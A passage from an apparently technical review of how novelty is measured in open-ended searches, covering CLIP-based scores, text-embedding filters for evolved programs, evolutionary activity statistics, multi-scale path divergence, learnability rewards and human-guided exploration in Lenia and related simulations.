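| Model with 100 personalities | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.089 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.088 |

The default model closed about three quarters of the gap between random choice and people on semantic recall, but only 3% on visual coverage, partly because the default archives contained dozens of near-copies of the same forms.

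To make the sessions more varied, Earle and colleagues gave the model a randomly chosen personality at the start of each one, such as a liking for the texture of feathers. A set of ten personalities didn't help much. One of the ten was a search for the red of terracotta clay, and it led the model to fill part of an archive with nearly identical red squares. With 100 or 1,000 personalities, both coverage scores rose, and the set of 1,000 matched the human archive on semantic coverage.

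Noisy, nondescript patterns made up 10–20% of the archives with 1,000 personalities but were almost absent in the other settings. Earle and colleagues suspect that some of these patterns work like adversarial images, with different personalities each seeing what they prefer in the same meaningless pattern. Some of the noise may simply reflect one personality's fondness for bad analogue television reception.

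The models' instructions were to evolve images that resemble familiar objects, not to optimise coverage. Only a separate experiment, which gave the model its full session history, added a request for novelty. So the noise isn't an example of a search exploiting a novelty score. If the images are adversarial, they fooled the models that chose them. The coverage scores then didn't penalise the noise, and a researcher who picked the setting with the best coverage would have picked the one with the most noise.

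The noise could account for much of the increase. Because of the way the program picks the centres, a coverage of r means the archive contains 101 images that are all at least r apart. An archive of 2,000 with 10–20% noise has 200 to 400 noisy images, enough to supply all 101. Recalculating coverage without them would show how much of the increase they account for. Semantic recall can't detect them either, because it uses only the best match for each object.

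A model can caption the same noise in many ways, so captions don't solve the problem. Earle and colleagues suggest captioning each image several times and measuring how much the captions vary. If one pattern were captioned as a tunnel, a flower and a galaxy, its contribution to semantic coverage would mean little.

### How much freedom to give the search

Kumar and colleagues left neural cellular automata out of their open-endedness search partly because they suspected the substrate was "overly expressive". They give the extreme case of a substrate whose parameters are all the pixels of a video. It could produce any video, including one whose 32 frames were chosen purely for the distances between their embeddings, but it would be useless for studying emergence because no simple rule generates the frames.

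A constrained substrate limits this kind of exploitation. A Life-like rule applies the same way to every cell, so a search can't adjust one corner of the picture to suit CLIP. Lenia gives the search more freedom. In ASAL's version, the search controls 45 numbers that govern the dynamics and 3,072 that set the colours of a small starting pattern, though the rule then transforms that pattern.

How much a constraint protects the score depends on the optimiser as well as the substrate. In the fooling-image experiments, evolution fooled AlexNet far more often with CPPNs than with separate pixels, even though separate pixels can represent any image that a CPPN can. Random changes to separate pixels mostly produce more static, while a small change to a CPPN can alter the whole picture in an organised way. In the CLIP experiments, gradient descent on free pixels did better than an evolutionary search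 restricted to a generator's images. Neural cellular automata may be the riskiest choice, because they are very flexible and researchers usually train them by gradient descent.

Constraints also don't change what the encoder responds to. When Etcheverry's team searched Lenia with a texture measure, they got stripes of many widths, even though every pattern obeyed Lenia's rules. And a tight constraint can exclude the behaviour a researcher hopes to find. Kumar and colleagues suspect that when their searches failed to match a prompt, it was often because the substrate couldn't express the target, not because the optimiser was weak.

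Neural cellular automata are still worth testing, and Kumar and colleagues call them a promising direction. A researcher could run the same open-endedness search on networks of increasing size with a fixed renderer, then ask people to compare the highest-scoring results from larger and smaller networks. If scores kept rising with network size but viewers stopped preferring the results from larger networks, the search would be using the extra freedom to exploit the encoder's weaknesses.

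## Language-model embeddings in searches over text and code

Open-ended searches that produce programs, task descriptions or messages instead of images can use a text encoder much as ASAL uses CLIP. Surface variation then means differences in wording, variable names or order. Superficial novelty is easier to detect in code than in images, because a researcher can run two programs and check whether they behave differently.

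### Filtering programs and retrieving tasks

*ShinkaEvolve* (2025), by Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, describes a system that evolves programs to solve a given problem. A language model writes a variant of an existing program, and the system runs it and scores the result. Because running programs can be slow, the system first embeds the editable part of the variant's code and finds the existing program with the most similar embedding. If the cosine similarity is above 0.95, another language model reads the code and decides whether the difference is meaningful. If the similarity is 0.95 or lower, the system runs the variant without this check.

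The second model can save a small but important edit from rejection, but it doesn't protect against superficial novelty. An old program rewritten in new words may score below 0.95 in similarity and never reach the second model. In ShinkaEvolve this mistake does little harm beyond a wasted test run, because programs survive mainly by performing well. A search that rewarded distance would reward the rewritten program for its new wording.

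OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor, Zhang, Cully and Clune introduced in 2024, uses embeddings for retrieval. A language model invents tasks for simulated robots, writing both a description and the code for the environment. Before the model proposes a new task, the system retrieves the tasks with the most similar embeddings from an archive of earlier ones and shows them to the model as context. After the model writes the new task, the system retrieves its nearest neighbours and uses a language model to judge whether the task is interesting compared with them.

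The language model therefore makes the final decision, but it compares the new task only with the tasks it is given. Suppose the archive contains "cross a narrow bridge" and the new task is "walk along a beam over a gap". If the encoder places the two far apart, retrieval may miss the earlier task and the model may approve a near-duplicate. Retrieving a few irrelevant tasks does less harm, because the model can ignore them.

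### A renamed program and a changed one

The following Python code finds the next state of one cell in the Game of Life. Cells are 0 or 1, and the edges of the grid wrap around.

```python
N, BORN, STAY = 64, "3", "23"

def count(grid, x, y):
    return sum(grid[(x+i) % N][(y+j) % N]
               for i in (-1, 0, 1)
               for j in (-1, 0, 1) if i or j)

def step(grid, x, y):
    rule = STAY if grid[x][y] else BORN
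    return str(count(grid, x, y)) in rule
```

Here is the same algorithm with the names changed and the parts in a different order:

```python
def next_state(board, row, col):
    digits = SURVIVE if board[row][col] else BIRTH
    return str(neighbours(board, row, col)) in digits

def neighbours(board, row, col):
    return sum(board[(row+a) % SIZE][(col+b) % SIZE]
               for a in (-1, 0, 1)
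               for b in (-1, 0, 1) if a or b)

SIZE, BIRTH, SURVIVE = 64, "3", "23"
```

Both programs always give the same answer. Now take the original and add one character to its first line:

```python
N, BORN, STAY = 64, "36", "23"
```

This turns the Game of Life into HighLife, the rule with the self-copying pattern. For anyone studying behaviour, any distance between the first two programs is superficial novelty, and a small distance between the Game of Life and HighLife understates how differently they behave.

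A text embedding will probably place the renamed program farther from the original than the HighLife version is, because renaming changed almost every line. Phrase overlap gives a rough idea of how much more the wording differs. *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of a text's words that lie outside any run of L words also found in a reference text, averaged over L from 5 to 12. By this measure, with the original program as the reference, the renamed version is 98% new and the HighLife version is 11% new.

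An encoder does more than count shared phrases. It may represent "grid" and "board" similarly because their meanings are similar, so the renamed program could still be close to the original. Meaningless names such as "q7" would remove that similarity. The direct test is to take many sets of an original program, a renamed copy and a copy with changed behaviour, embed them with the encoder the search will use, and count how often the renamed copy is farther from the original than the other copy is.

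### How much wording affects text embeddings

Chen and colleagues collected 58,090 responses from three language models to creative-writing, open-ended and mathematical prompts, and scored each response's novelty in three ways. The first was the embedding distance to the nearest of ten reference responses, the same nearest-match rule as in the open-endedness score. The second was the phrase measure above, and the third was a language model's rating from 1 to 5.

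Across single responses, embedding novelty had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the phrase measure and 0.79 with the judge. New ideas usually come in new words, so these figures alone can't show whether the embedding responds to the ideas or the words. A partial correlation helps, because it removes the part of a relation that a third measure accounts for. The judge and the phrase measure correlated at 0.66, which gives

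$$r_{\text{emb, phrase}\,\mid\,\text{judge}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.79\times 0.66}{\sqrt{(1-0.79^2)(1-0.66^2)}} \approx 0.60$$

The same calculation gives 0.58 between the embedding and the judge after allowing for phrases. Embedding novelty therefore seems to follow wording about as strongly as it follows the judge's ratings of novelty. This estimate is rough because a five-point rating misses small differences in ideas, some of which may contribute to the 0.60.

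The team also tested a search that relies on such distances. They generated 640 candidate system prompts (standing instructions to a model) and wanted ten that would lead to varied and original responses. One method chose prompts whose own embeddings were far apart. The other chose prompts that changed the model's behaviour, measured by how much the model's probabilities for the words of sample responses differed between prompts.

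| | Chosen by embedding distance | Chosen by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Good and novel responses, Qwen3-1.7B | 38.7% | 51.5% |
| Good and novel responses, Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8% | 65.8% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that embedding distance rewards prompts for being worded differently, not necessarily for making the model behave differently. Their comparison is somewhat biased toward the behavioural method, because that method also preferred prompts that moved the model away from its default behaviour, and the judge defined novelty as departure from the default responses. The variety within each set of ten responses is a fairer test, and on it the behavioural method gained only 0.04 points out of 5 on the Qwen model and about 0.3 on the Llama model. A separate test supports their conclusion more clearly, because both novelty and diversity fell substantially when they replaced behavioural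 distance with prompt similarity in their full search.

### Programs that fight in Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (2026), led by Akarsh Kumar, who also led the ASAL paper, measures both code and behaviour. It uses Core War, a 1980s game in which small assembly-like programs, called warriors, share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. A language model writes and modifies the warriors. In each round, the search evolves a new warrior to beat the champions of all previous rounds, so the set of opponents keeps growing.

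Kumar's team represented a warrior's source code by its text embedding and its behaviour by its results against a set of human-written warriors. Over the rounds, warriors from independent runs became more alike in behaviour, but their code did not converge in the same way. The team compares this with convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at similar solutions.

A researcher who had only the code embeddings could easily have concluded that the runs were still exploring different possibilities. If the purpose is to find new ways of fighting, much of that remaining variety may be superficial. Some of it could come from comments and labels, which don't affect how a warrior fights. Removing comments and giving labels standard names before computing the embeddings would show how much of the variety comes from them.

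Two warriors that beat the same opponents by different strategies can look identical under the measure of behaviour. The results also have less room to vary as warriors improve. If every match were either won or lost, the variance of its result would be p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning, and would fall from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.09 at p = 0.9. Part of the convergence could therefore reflect warriors winning more often rather than their strategies becoming more alike. Recording how each warrior uses memory during a fight would help to distinguish these two explanations.

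### Asking a judge to ignore wording

*TerraLingua* (2026) uses a language model instead of embeddings to measure the novelty of text. In its simulation, agents controlled by a language model move around a grid, look for food, reproduce and die. They can leave notes that later agents read and edit. A separate language model, which has no influence on the simulation, compares each new note with all earlier ones and scores its novelty from 0 to 5. This model is instructed to look for "conceptual divergence, not superficial linguistic variation", and the final score is the average of five attempts.

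Most notes scored zero, as expected if the judge ignored rewording. But a note's score also depends on when it appears. "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 because it was the first note in its run.

This makes simulations of different lengths hard to compare. When food was plentiful and agents had longer memories, 1.06% of notes scored above 4.2, compared with 0.21% in the standard setting. But those populations lasted 419 steps on average, compared with 1,671, so a larger share of their notes may have been early ones with little competition.

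*TerraLingua* also traces which notes built on earlier ones. The longest chains averaged 102 links with plentiful food and 175 in the standard setting, which the paper interprets as more novelty but less accumulation when food is plentiful. Runs with plentiful food were shorter, however, which weakens this interpretation too. Averaged over the length of a typical run, the longest chains grew by about 0.24 links per step with plentiful food and 0.10 in the standard setting. Comparing both settings after the same number of steps and notes would be fairer.

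### Why text encoders often agree

Several studies report that the choice of text encoder hardly affects their results. Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) found the highest agreement, in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*. They asked 35 language models to connect unrelated things, for example by finding a chain of facts from radio to the Milky Way. They measured an answer's originality as its average distance from the five most similar parts of other answers, much like the novelty formula ρ with k = 5. The models' overall rankings had rank correlations of at least 0.998 across three encoders.

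This agreement reflects more than novelty. An answer that fails a pass-or-fail test, for example because it contains a false fact, gets zero on everything, including originality. In the task of finding chains of facts, the models' pass rates ranged from 30% to 78%. Dividing each model's originality score by its pass rate gives a much narrower range, roughly 0.29 to 0.38. The pass rate, which doesn't depend on the encoder, therefore accounts for much of the difference between models.

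Chen and colleagues compared novelty scores from three encoders. They averaged each encoder's scores within each of 60 conditions, which were combinations of a language model, a set of prompts and a way of generating responses. The rank correlations between pairs of encoders on these averages were 0.97 to 0.99. The encoders' averages also correlated with the judge's scores at 0.90 to 0.92.

The encoders' diversity scores, which measure how much ten responses to one prompt differ from each other, still correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.98, but with the judge's scores at only 0.52 to 0.67. Random noise can't explain this gap, because both the encoders' and the judge's averages were very stable when the team recalculated them on separate halves of the prompts. As with image encoders, the encoders' agreement with one another is evidence of reliability but not of validity.

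The encoders in both studies were trained to compare texts. BERT, an influential language model from 2018, was instead trained to fill in missing words, and it can be an outlier in comparisons with newer encoders. The likely reason is that its word vectors point in broadly similar directions, so even unrelated words have fairly high cosine similarity (Ethayarajh, 2019).

A simple model shows why this matters for a fixed threshold. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a shared vector of length a and a distinctive part of length one at right angles to it. If the distinctive parts of two texts have cosine similarity s, the full embeddings have

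$$\cos = \frac{a^2+s}{a^2+1}$$

With a = 3, two texts with nothing distinctive in common have a similarity of 0.90. A threshold of 0.95 would then flag any pair with s above 0.5. The shared vector doesn't change the order of the pairs in this model, so two encoders could rank them identically and still flag different programs as duplicates at the same threshold.

Setting the threshold separately for each encoder avoids some of this problem. Schapiro and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.674 to decide when two models had invented the same thing, because only 1% of all pairs of properties in their data were more similar. Using a percentile makes the filter equally strict with every encoder, but pairs above the threshold may still differ in meaning.

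### Ranking systems and judging single texts

Comparing the originality of systems in a benchmark can involve averaging over thousands of texts, but a search usually requires determining whether a single text or program is new, which is much harder. The results from Chen and colleagues show how much the agreement between embedding novelty and the judge depends on what is compared.

| What is compared | Rank correlation with the judge |
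|---|---|
| Averages for the 60 conditions | 0.91 |
| Single responses, across all prompts | 0.79 |
| Single responses, leaving out ordinary sampling | 0.70 |
| The ten responses to one prompt by one method | 0.38 |

The third row is more informative than the second. The references were responses from ordinary sampling, so responses from ordinary sampling got the lowest possible novelty almost automatically, which raised the correlation.

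The last row is closest to the case where a search chooses among several candidates for the same task. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.38 means that the embedding and the judge put two responses in the same order about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When Chen and colleagues ranked whole methods, the two measures agreed on about 92% of pairs.

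Averaging explains most of the difference. Each condition contains nearly a thousand responses, so errors that make some responses seem too novel and others not novel enough largely cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove errors that affect a whole condition, so if one method always produced unusual wording, its average embedding novelty would stay too high however many responses the researchers collected.

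The judge is also imperfect. For responses from one model, the novelty ratings of five judges had pairwise rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.80, so the embedding's 0.70 is about as high as the agreement between two judges. But when two judges compared responses to the same prompt, they preferred opposite responses in only 1.5% to 6.1% of cases. Many of the other cases were ties, which also lower a rank correlation. Chen and colleagues note that agreement among language models can't replace human ratings.

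For ShinkaEvolve, this supports using the embedding to find suspected duplicates and another method to decide whether they are duplicates. The same caution applies to the captions in the Picbreeder experiments, where a few oddly captioned images could raise semantic coverage. A search that keeps the most distant candidates selects for errors that inflate distance, so those errors don't average out.

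Even a reliable ranking of systems may not predict their creative achievement. Psychologists use semantic distance tests to measure creativity. In the best known, the Divergent Association Task, participants list words that are as different from each other as possible, and the score is based on the distances between the words' embeddings. Schapiro and colleagues, citing a 2026 study also led by Schapiro, report that such tests often predict language models' creative achievement poorly, including in scientific ideation and creative writing.

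A model can list "volcano", "spoon" and "justice" without being able to write a good story or propose a useful experiment. The test measures the distance between words, but a story or an experiment also has to make sense. The finding concerns tests of whole models, so it doesn't show that embedding distance is useless for filtering programs. But before using text distance to choose a model for an open-ended search, a team should check that higher-scoring models produce better discoveries.

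## Measures of novelty that look past appearance

Researchers who don't trust an encoder can instead measure how long evolved things survive, how the parts of a simulation move, or how quickly a model learns an output. A person can also steer the search directly. Each approach filters out some superficial variation but depends on a choice that can mislead researchers in a new way.

### Counting what survives

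Evolutionary activity statistics treat an innovation as important if it lasts. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, give every component of an evolving system a counter that goes up by one for each time step in which the component exists. A component can be a gene, a genotype (an organism's whole genetic description) or a family of species. If aᵢ(t) is the counter of component i and D(t) is the number of components present, the mean activity is

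$$\bar{A}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_i a_i(t)$$

Some components last a long time by luck. To account for this, Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow" alongside the simulation. It has the same number of births and deaths at the same times, but the individuals that reproduce and die are chosen at random. A component that lasts longer than expected from the shadow has probably survived because it is useful. In their most open-ended class of systems, such components keep appearing and diversity grows without limit.

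The fossil record fell into that class, but Echo, a simulation in which agents fight, trade and mate, did not. The comparison is imperfect because the components were families of species in the fossil record and genotypes in Echo. Bedau and colleagues acknowledge that a system can belong to different classes at different levels of description.

Changing the palette doesn't affect these statistics, since no component appears or disappears. However, survival isn't the same as novelty. Suppose a population has ten components, one of which never dies while the other nine are constantly replaced and have an average age of 5. The mean activity is 104.5 after 1,000 steps and 1,004.5 after 10,000, and all of that growth comes from the component that never changes.

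In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues note that using the median instead of the mean helps with this problem, but it also fails if more than half of the components are stable. They prefer to count changes among the components that pass a persistence filter. The filter labels every organism's lineage at one moment, waits a fixed number of generations, and passes only the organisms that still have living descendants.

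| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Change | Components that pass now but did not at the previous check |
| Novelty | Components that pass now and have never passed before |
| Complexity | The largest number of informative sites in any genome that passes |
| Ecology | How many different components pass and how evenly common they are |

Dolson and colleagues recommend reducing each genome to its informative sites before comparing genomes. A site is informative if removing or blanking it lowers the organism's fitness. This reduction removes surface variation, so two genomes that differ only in a site with no effect on fitness become identical. It can also miss real information. If a genome has two copies of a useful gene, removing either one may not lower fitness, so neither copy counts as informative.

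The wait must also be long enough to filter out neutral variants. Without selection, it typically takes about 2N generations before every member of an asexual population of size N descends from a single original member. Dolson and colleagues waited only N generations in one of their two test systems, so some neutral variants could pass. They argue that selection shortens the time needed, and that some drift is worth keeping because it is part of evolution.

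The filter sometimes rightly includes colour. In Chromaria, a simulation to which Soros applied an early version of these metrics, coloured agents can reproduce only where the surroundings match their own colour, so Soros classified species by coloration. A new colour there can let agents reproduce in new places, so it is reasonable to count it as novel.

*Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* argues that some of the toolbox's metrics make sense only in Avida, a simulation of self-copying programs. That seems too strong, since Dolson and colleagues also tested them on strings of zeros and ones evolving under a simple fitness function. But the metrics need lineages, and the complexity metric needs something like a genome. The Game of Life and ordinary Lenia have neither unless a researcher first decides what counts as an organism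 and tracks it.

### A curiosity-driven search in Flow-Lenia

Flow-Lenia makes this easier. It conserves the total amount of matter, and each piece of matter can carry its own rule parameters, which move with it and sometimes mutate. A set of parameters can therefore serve as a genotype.

Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, searched for simulations that differed in three kinds of system-wide measure. One is a form of evolutionary activity:

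$$EA = \sum_i \sum_t \Big(\max\big(0,\; p_i(t)-p_i(t-1)\big)\Big)^2$$

Here pᵢ(t) is the share of all matter that carries parameter set i at time t. Squaring the increases gives small random fluctuations little weight. The other measures are the size of an MP4 video of the simulation, used as a proxy for complexity, and the entropy of the final distribution of matter at five resolutions.

The search used the same kind of goal-based algorithm that Reinke and colleagues used in Lenia, but picked its goals in the space of these measures. Michel and colleagues divided each of the seven dimensions into five intervals, giving 78,125 bins, and counted the bins that contained at least one simulation. The search filled 576 bins, compared with 205 for random parameters, though many of the bins may be impossible to reach.

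The search was designed to spread out in this same space, so the count shows only that it worked, not that the simulations differ in ways that matter. The videos are more informative. Michel and colleagues describe large patterns that consume smaller ones, dense clusters like bacterial colonies, and single parameter sets that gradually take over all the matter. They judged these by eye and found that the most interesting simulations had a balance of several measures instead of an extreme value of one.

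They also reran 40 varied simulations at six grid sizes and seven durations, for 1,680 runs in total. On the largest grid, 1,536 cells wide, some runs formed coherent structures bigger than the whole 256-cell grid of the original search. At this scale, the entropies at the coarsest resolutions became almost identical across simulations and could no longer distinguish them.

The activity formula's total depends on how often the researcher samples, a bias similar to one in the open-endedness score. A parameter set that grows from nothing to 40% of the matter between two samples contributes 0.16, but only 0.04 if the same growth is spread equally over four sampling intervals. This bias does not always change comparisons. When Michel and colleagues compared rules for deciding which parameters a cell adopts when streams of matter meet, the ranking was the same at all four sampling intervals they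 tried.

The formula also ignores whether a parameter set has dominated before, so two sets that take turns dominating the grid add to the total forever. Parameter sets count as the same genotype only if they are identical, so even a mutation with no effect on behaviour creates a new one. When the simulation averaged the parameters of merging streams, almost every pixel ended up with its own genotype, none of them spread, and the measured activity was close to zero.

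The video measure still depends on appearance. A flickering palette can make a video harder to compress, and Michel and colleagues found that chaotic stages compressed poorly while stable patterns compressed well. A large compressed file can therefore result from disorder, as can a large pixel distance.

### Multi-scale path divergence

Akhtyrchenko and colleagues propose a measure, multi-scale path divergence (MSPD), that starts from how each small part of a system tends to change over a short time and uses neither genomes nor images. They call this tendency the part's local transition law. For a particle, it is the distribution of its movements, and for a cell in an automaton, it is how often each arrangement of neighbours leads to each next state.

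At each moment, the heterogeneity of the system is the average distance between the transition laws of two randomly chosen parts. If a share p of the parts follows law L₁ and the rest follow L₂, it is

$$H = 2p(1-p)\,D(L_1, L_2)$$

where D is the distance between the two laws. H is zero if every part behaves alike, and for a given pair of laws it is largest when the parts divide equally between them.

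MSPD measures how heterogeneity varies over time, not how large it is. Let h be the heterogeneity over a whole run and hᵣ the same record after averaging over stretches of length r. Then

$$\mathrm{MSPD} = \int \frac{\lVert \partial_{\log r} h_r \rVert^2}{\lVert h_r \rVert^2+\eta^2}\; q(d\log r)$$

The numerator is large if lengthening the stretches changes the averaged record a lot. The denominator adjusts for the overall level of heterogeneity. The small constant η keeps tiny values from producing large scores, and q sets the weight of each timescale. If heterogeneity is constant, averaging changes nothing at any timescale, so the numerator and the score are zero. Two groups of particles that always move differently therefore score zero, however different they are.

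A simple version of the computed score, without η, shows what does count towards it. The calculation replaces each neighbouring pair in a record of eight values with its average, then divides the squared error this causes by the sum of squares of the values before averaging. It repeats both steps on the averages until one value is left. The score is the mean of the three results.

| Heterogeneity in eight successive periods | Score |
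|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.17 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.17 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 |

A lasting change scores the same as endless alternation, so a high MSPD doesn't mean that new things keep happening. ASAL's score avoids this fault by comparing each frame with the whole history. The single brief burst in the last row gets the highest possible score in this version. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues warn that collisions or short bursts among a few particles can raise heterogeneity even when the system as a whole isn't changing.

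Their tests on artificial particle systems with known behaviour came out mostly as intended. Static particles scored zero, and a single blob moving across the space scored almost zero, since all its particles move alike. A blob that split into groups moving in different directions scored highest. But the score stayed low when every particle changed velocity at the same moment, so MSPD can miss a dramatic change if all parts of the system undergo it together.

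### What the MSPD experiments found

Akhtyrchenko and colleagues then tested three claims on Life-like automata, Flow-Lenia and Particle Life++. The table shows how many independent runs or groups went in the predicted direction.

| Claim | Life-like automata | Flow-Lenia | Particle Life++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for high MSPD finds higher scores than random parameters do | Top rule of all 262,144 beat random rules | 9 of 10 | 7 of 7 |
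| States with high heterogeneity have more varied futures | Positive trend | 10 of 10 | No measurable effect |
| Disrupting the layout early has a larger lasting effect in high-MSPD systems | Not tested | 7 of 10 | 6 of 7 |

The search shows only that an optimiser can raise the score it optimises. In Flow-Lenia, the final comparison also reused the starting states and random events from the search, so it is unknown whether the selected rules would score well with different ones.

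The claim about varied futures is more interesting. In Flow-Lenia, the team restarted the simulation from saved states with different random events and measured how far the futures diverged. They used distances from the same version of CLIP as ASAL, despite their own caution about such images. Colour in these images also depends on the parameters that mutate, so a mutation can change a frame before it changes any behaviour. Mutations were equally frequent after both kinds of state, so this wouldn't obviously favour the claim. The test on Life-like automata counted the cells that differed, so it didn't need CLIP. In Particle Life++, the futures soon became alike again, and the team left that substrate out of the claim.

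To test for lasting effects in Flow-Lenia, the researchers divided the world into nine compartments with walls, removed the walls halfway through, and compared the outcome with runs that never had walls. They had planned to use 20,000 steps as the deciding duration. The result at that duration was 7 of 10, and chance alone would produce a result at least that high 17% of the time. At 5,000 steps it was 8 of 10 (p = 0.055). In Particle Life++, where they shuffled regions of the world instead, the p-value was 0.063. These distances also came from CLIP. The paper's abstract overstates the results by presenting all three claims as established and as holding on the other two substrates.

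The preregistered plan contained two more claims. The first was that stable roles within the system are easiest to tell apart at the timescale MSPD selects, which the experiments did not confirm. The second was that searching for MSPD produces ecosystems as rich as those found with neural-network objectives. The team dropped this claim because they found no way to measure richness, and they also put off a direct comparison of the scores. So there is no evidence yet on whether MSPD finds better simulations than ASAL does.

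### Rewarding what a model can learn

Hughes and colleagues require an open-ended system's outputs to be learnable as well as novel. Ren (2026), in *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable*, turns a similar idea into a reward for single images. A model tries to predict or match an image, takes a few learning steps on it, and tries again. The reward is the improvement:

$$R = L_0 - L_T$$

L₀ is the model's error when it first sees an image, and L_T is its error after T learning steps. A familiar image scores low because L₀ is already low. Noise should score low because learning barely reduces the error.

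In tests on small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the plain improvement still gave too much reward to noisy images, because they start with a very large error. Ren therefore multiplied the improvement by two terms, one favouring a chosen level of initial error and the other a low final error. The combined reward ranked Korean characters, which the model had never seen, above noisy digits that were equally unfamiliar at first.

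Some evidence suggests that this reward depends on more than texture. When the model could adjust only the last layer of its image decoder, which handles fine texture, it barely improved on any kind of image. Adjusting only the first layer, which handles more abstract features, recovered most of the reward.

Photographic images were harder. In preliminary tests with DINOv2 features, Ren tried a model that reconstructs the features and a classifier, and both produced degenerate images. Ren suspects that reconstruction depended too much on low-level detail, and that the classifier had too few constraints and no neighbouring concepts to contrast with. A good encoder therefore isn't enough to make learnability a useful reward.

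The version that worked better uses CLIP and a text prompt. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes a picture from a prompt such as "a photo of a daisy". A small adjustable part of CLIP's text encoder then learns to match that picture, and the reward is the gain in similarity. The search changes the prompt's embedding to increase the reward. Limiting the size of the adjustable part, which Ren calls its rank, keeps the pictures closer to the prompt.

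| Source of the pictures | Share that still show the subject | Distance from ordinary samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Stable Diffusion | 96% | 0.11 |
| Learnability reward, rank 4 | 62% | 0.41 |
| Learnability reward, rank 8 | 27% | 0.53 |
| Learnability reward, rank 32 | 7% | 0.66 |
| Pushing pictures away from reference images | 28% | 0.58 |

A vision-language model judged whether each picture showed the subject. The distances, measured only for pictures that passed this check, are DINOv2 distances to the nearest of 1,000 ordinary samples. By these two measures, the learnability reward did no better than pushing pictures away from examples. Ren finds the results more varied in colour, texture and composition, but no independent viewers judged them.

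Surface variation clearly remains. The selected pictures include golden retrievers in unusual colours and a daisy with petals like ink strokes.

Using this reward in artificial life would also require a memory. Ren resets the model before each image, so the same image can receive the full reward every time it appears. As future work, Ren suggests a model that remembers earlier images. Such a model would be closer to the observer that Hughes and colleagues describe, and it would give no reward for a repeated frame once it had learned that frame.

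### Letting people steer

A person can correct a search when its measure goes wrong. Morel, Moulin-Frier and Barla (2025), in *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance*, let a user set a condition that patterns should meet, such as a range for the share of the image that is dark. The user can change the condition at any time, and the system then relabels all past results so they can still be used.

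The search resembles the one in Flow-Lenia, with ten features of the final image as its space. Half the time, it picks a starting point only from past runs that meet the user's condition. The rest of the time, it picks from all past runs, in case the user later wants something else. Because some features can outweigh others, each comparison uses three features chosen at random.

Morel and colleagues tested this on Lenia and on Gray-Scott, a simulation of two reacting chemicals that forms spots and stripes. They required 60–70% of the image to be non-empty.

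| | Random parameters | Same search without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray-Scott, patterns that met the condition | 0.68% | 5.6% | 13.7% |
| Lenia, patterns that met the condition | 8.3% | 11.0% | 19.5% |
| Gray-Scott, seconds per suitable pattern | 22.8 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| Lenia, seconds per suitable pattern | 9.2 | 7.5 | 4.3 |

Guidance also increased the variety of suitable patterns but left the overall variety almost unchanged. Morel and colleagues measured variety by texture features of the final image, so a change in texture counts as novelty whether or not the user cares about it.

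The feedback in these tests was a single condition, fixed in advance, which is far less than the repeated ratings HOLMES needed. But no real users took part, so nobody knows how often a person would have to revise the condition to get what they want. The method also works only if users can express what they want as a number. Morel and colleagues suggest letting people label examples instead, which would help with qualities that are easy to recognise but hard to define.

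### A change of colour and a division

Suppose two creatures start out identical in Flow-Lenia, where all the measures can apply. The renderer slowly turns one from blue to red, and nothing else about it changes. The other stretches and begins to divide into two halves, which move apart and keep the same parameters.

| Measure | Response to the new colour | Response to the division | Can it tell them apart? |
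|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary activity | None | None | No |
| Video file size | Probably rises | Probably rises | Not reliably |
| Entropy of matter | None | Usually changes | Yes |
| MSPD | None | Rises | Yes |
| Learnability | Depends on the model | Probably positive | Only if the model ignores colour |
| Human guidance | Depends on the condition | Depends on the condition | Yes, with a suitable condition |

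Evolutionary activity misses the division because dividing doesn't change the share of matter that carries each parameter set. It would increase if a mutation had made division possible and then spread. It can even rank the creature that turns red above the one that divides. In Michel and colleagues' images, colour represents the local parameters, so a creature may turn red because a mutation has spread through it. If the mutation doesn't affect behaviour, the new colour is superficial, but the mutation's spread still raises the activity. The informative-site filter from MODES could remove such a mutation if the researcher can measure its effect on reproduction.

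Entropy differs between these two creatures, but division and movement can change it by the same amount. At a coarse resolution, a whole creature may fit inside one block, giving an entropy of zero. If it divides into equal halves in separate blocks, the entropy is log 2, or 0.69. The entropy is also log 2 if the creature stays whole but drifts until half of it is in each of two blocks.

MSPD handles movement better. While the creature moves as one body, its parts have similar transition laws, so heterogeneity is near zero. As the halves separate, heterogeneity rises to about half the distance between their laws and stays there, much like the second record in the toy calculation. The palette has no effect because the calculation uses only the movement of matter.

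A learnability reward would probably respond to both creatures if its model received colour images, because a red version of a familiar body is new at first and easy to learn. Converting the frames to greyscale would help only if the blue and the red were equally bright, so training the model beforehand on many palettes would be safer.

With human guidance, the best condition would be a count of separate bodies, because the share of non-empty pixels, which Morel and colleagues used, might hardly change when a creature divides. The user would also need to see the whole run, since a final image can't show that one creature became two.

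Even the measures that separate the two cases don't detect reproduction. A creature that breaks into two dying fragments could raise both the entropy and MSPD as much as one that divides successfully. To tell these outcomes apart, a researcher would have to follow each piece and check whether it grows back into the original form.
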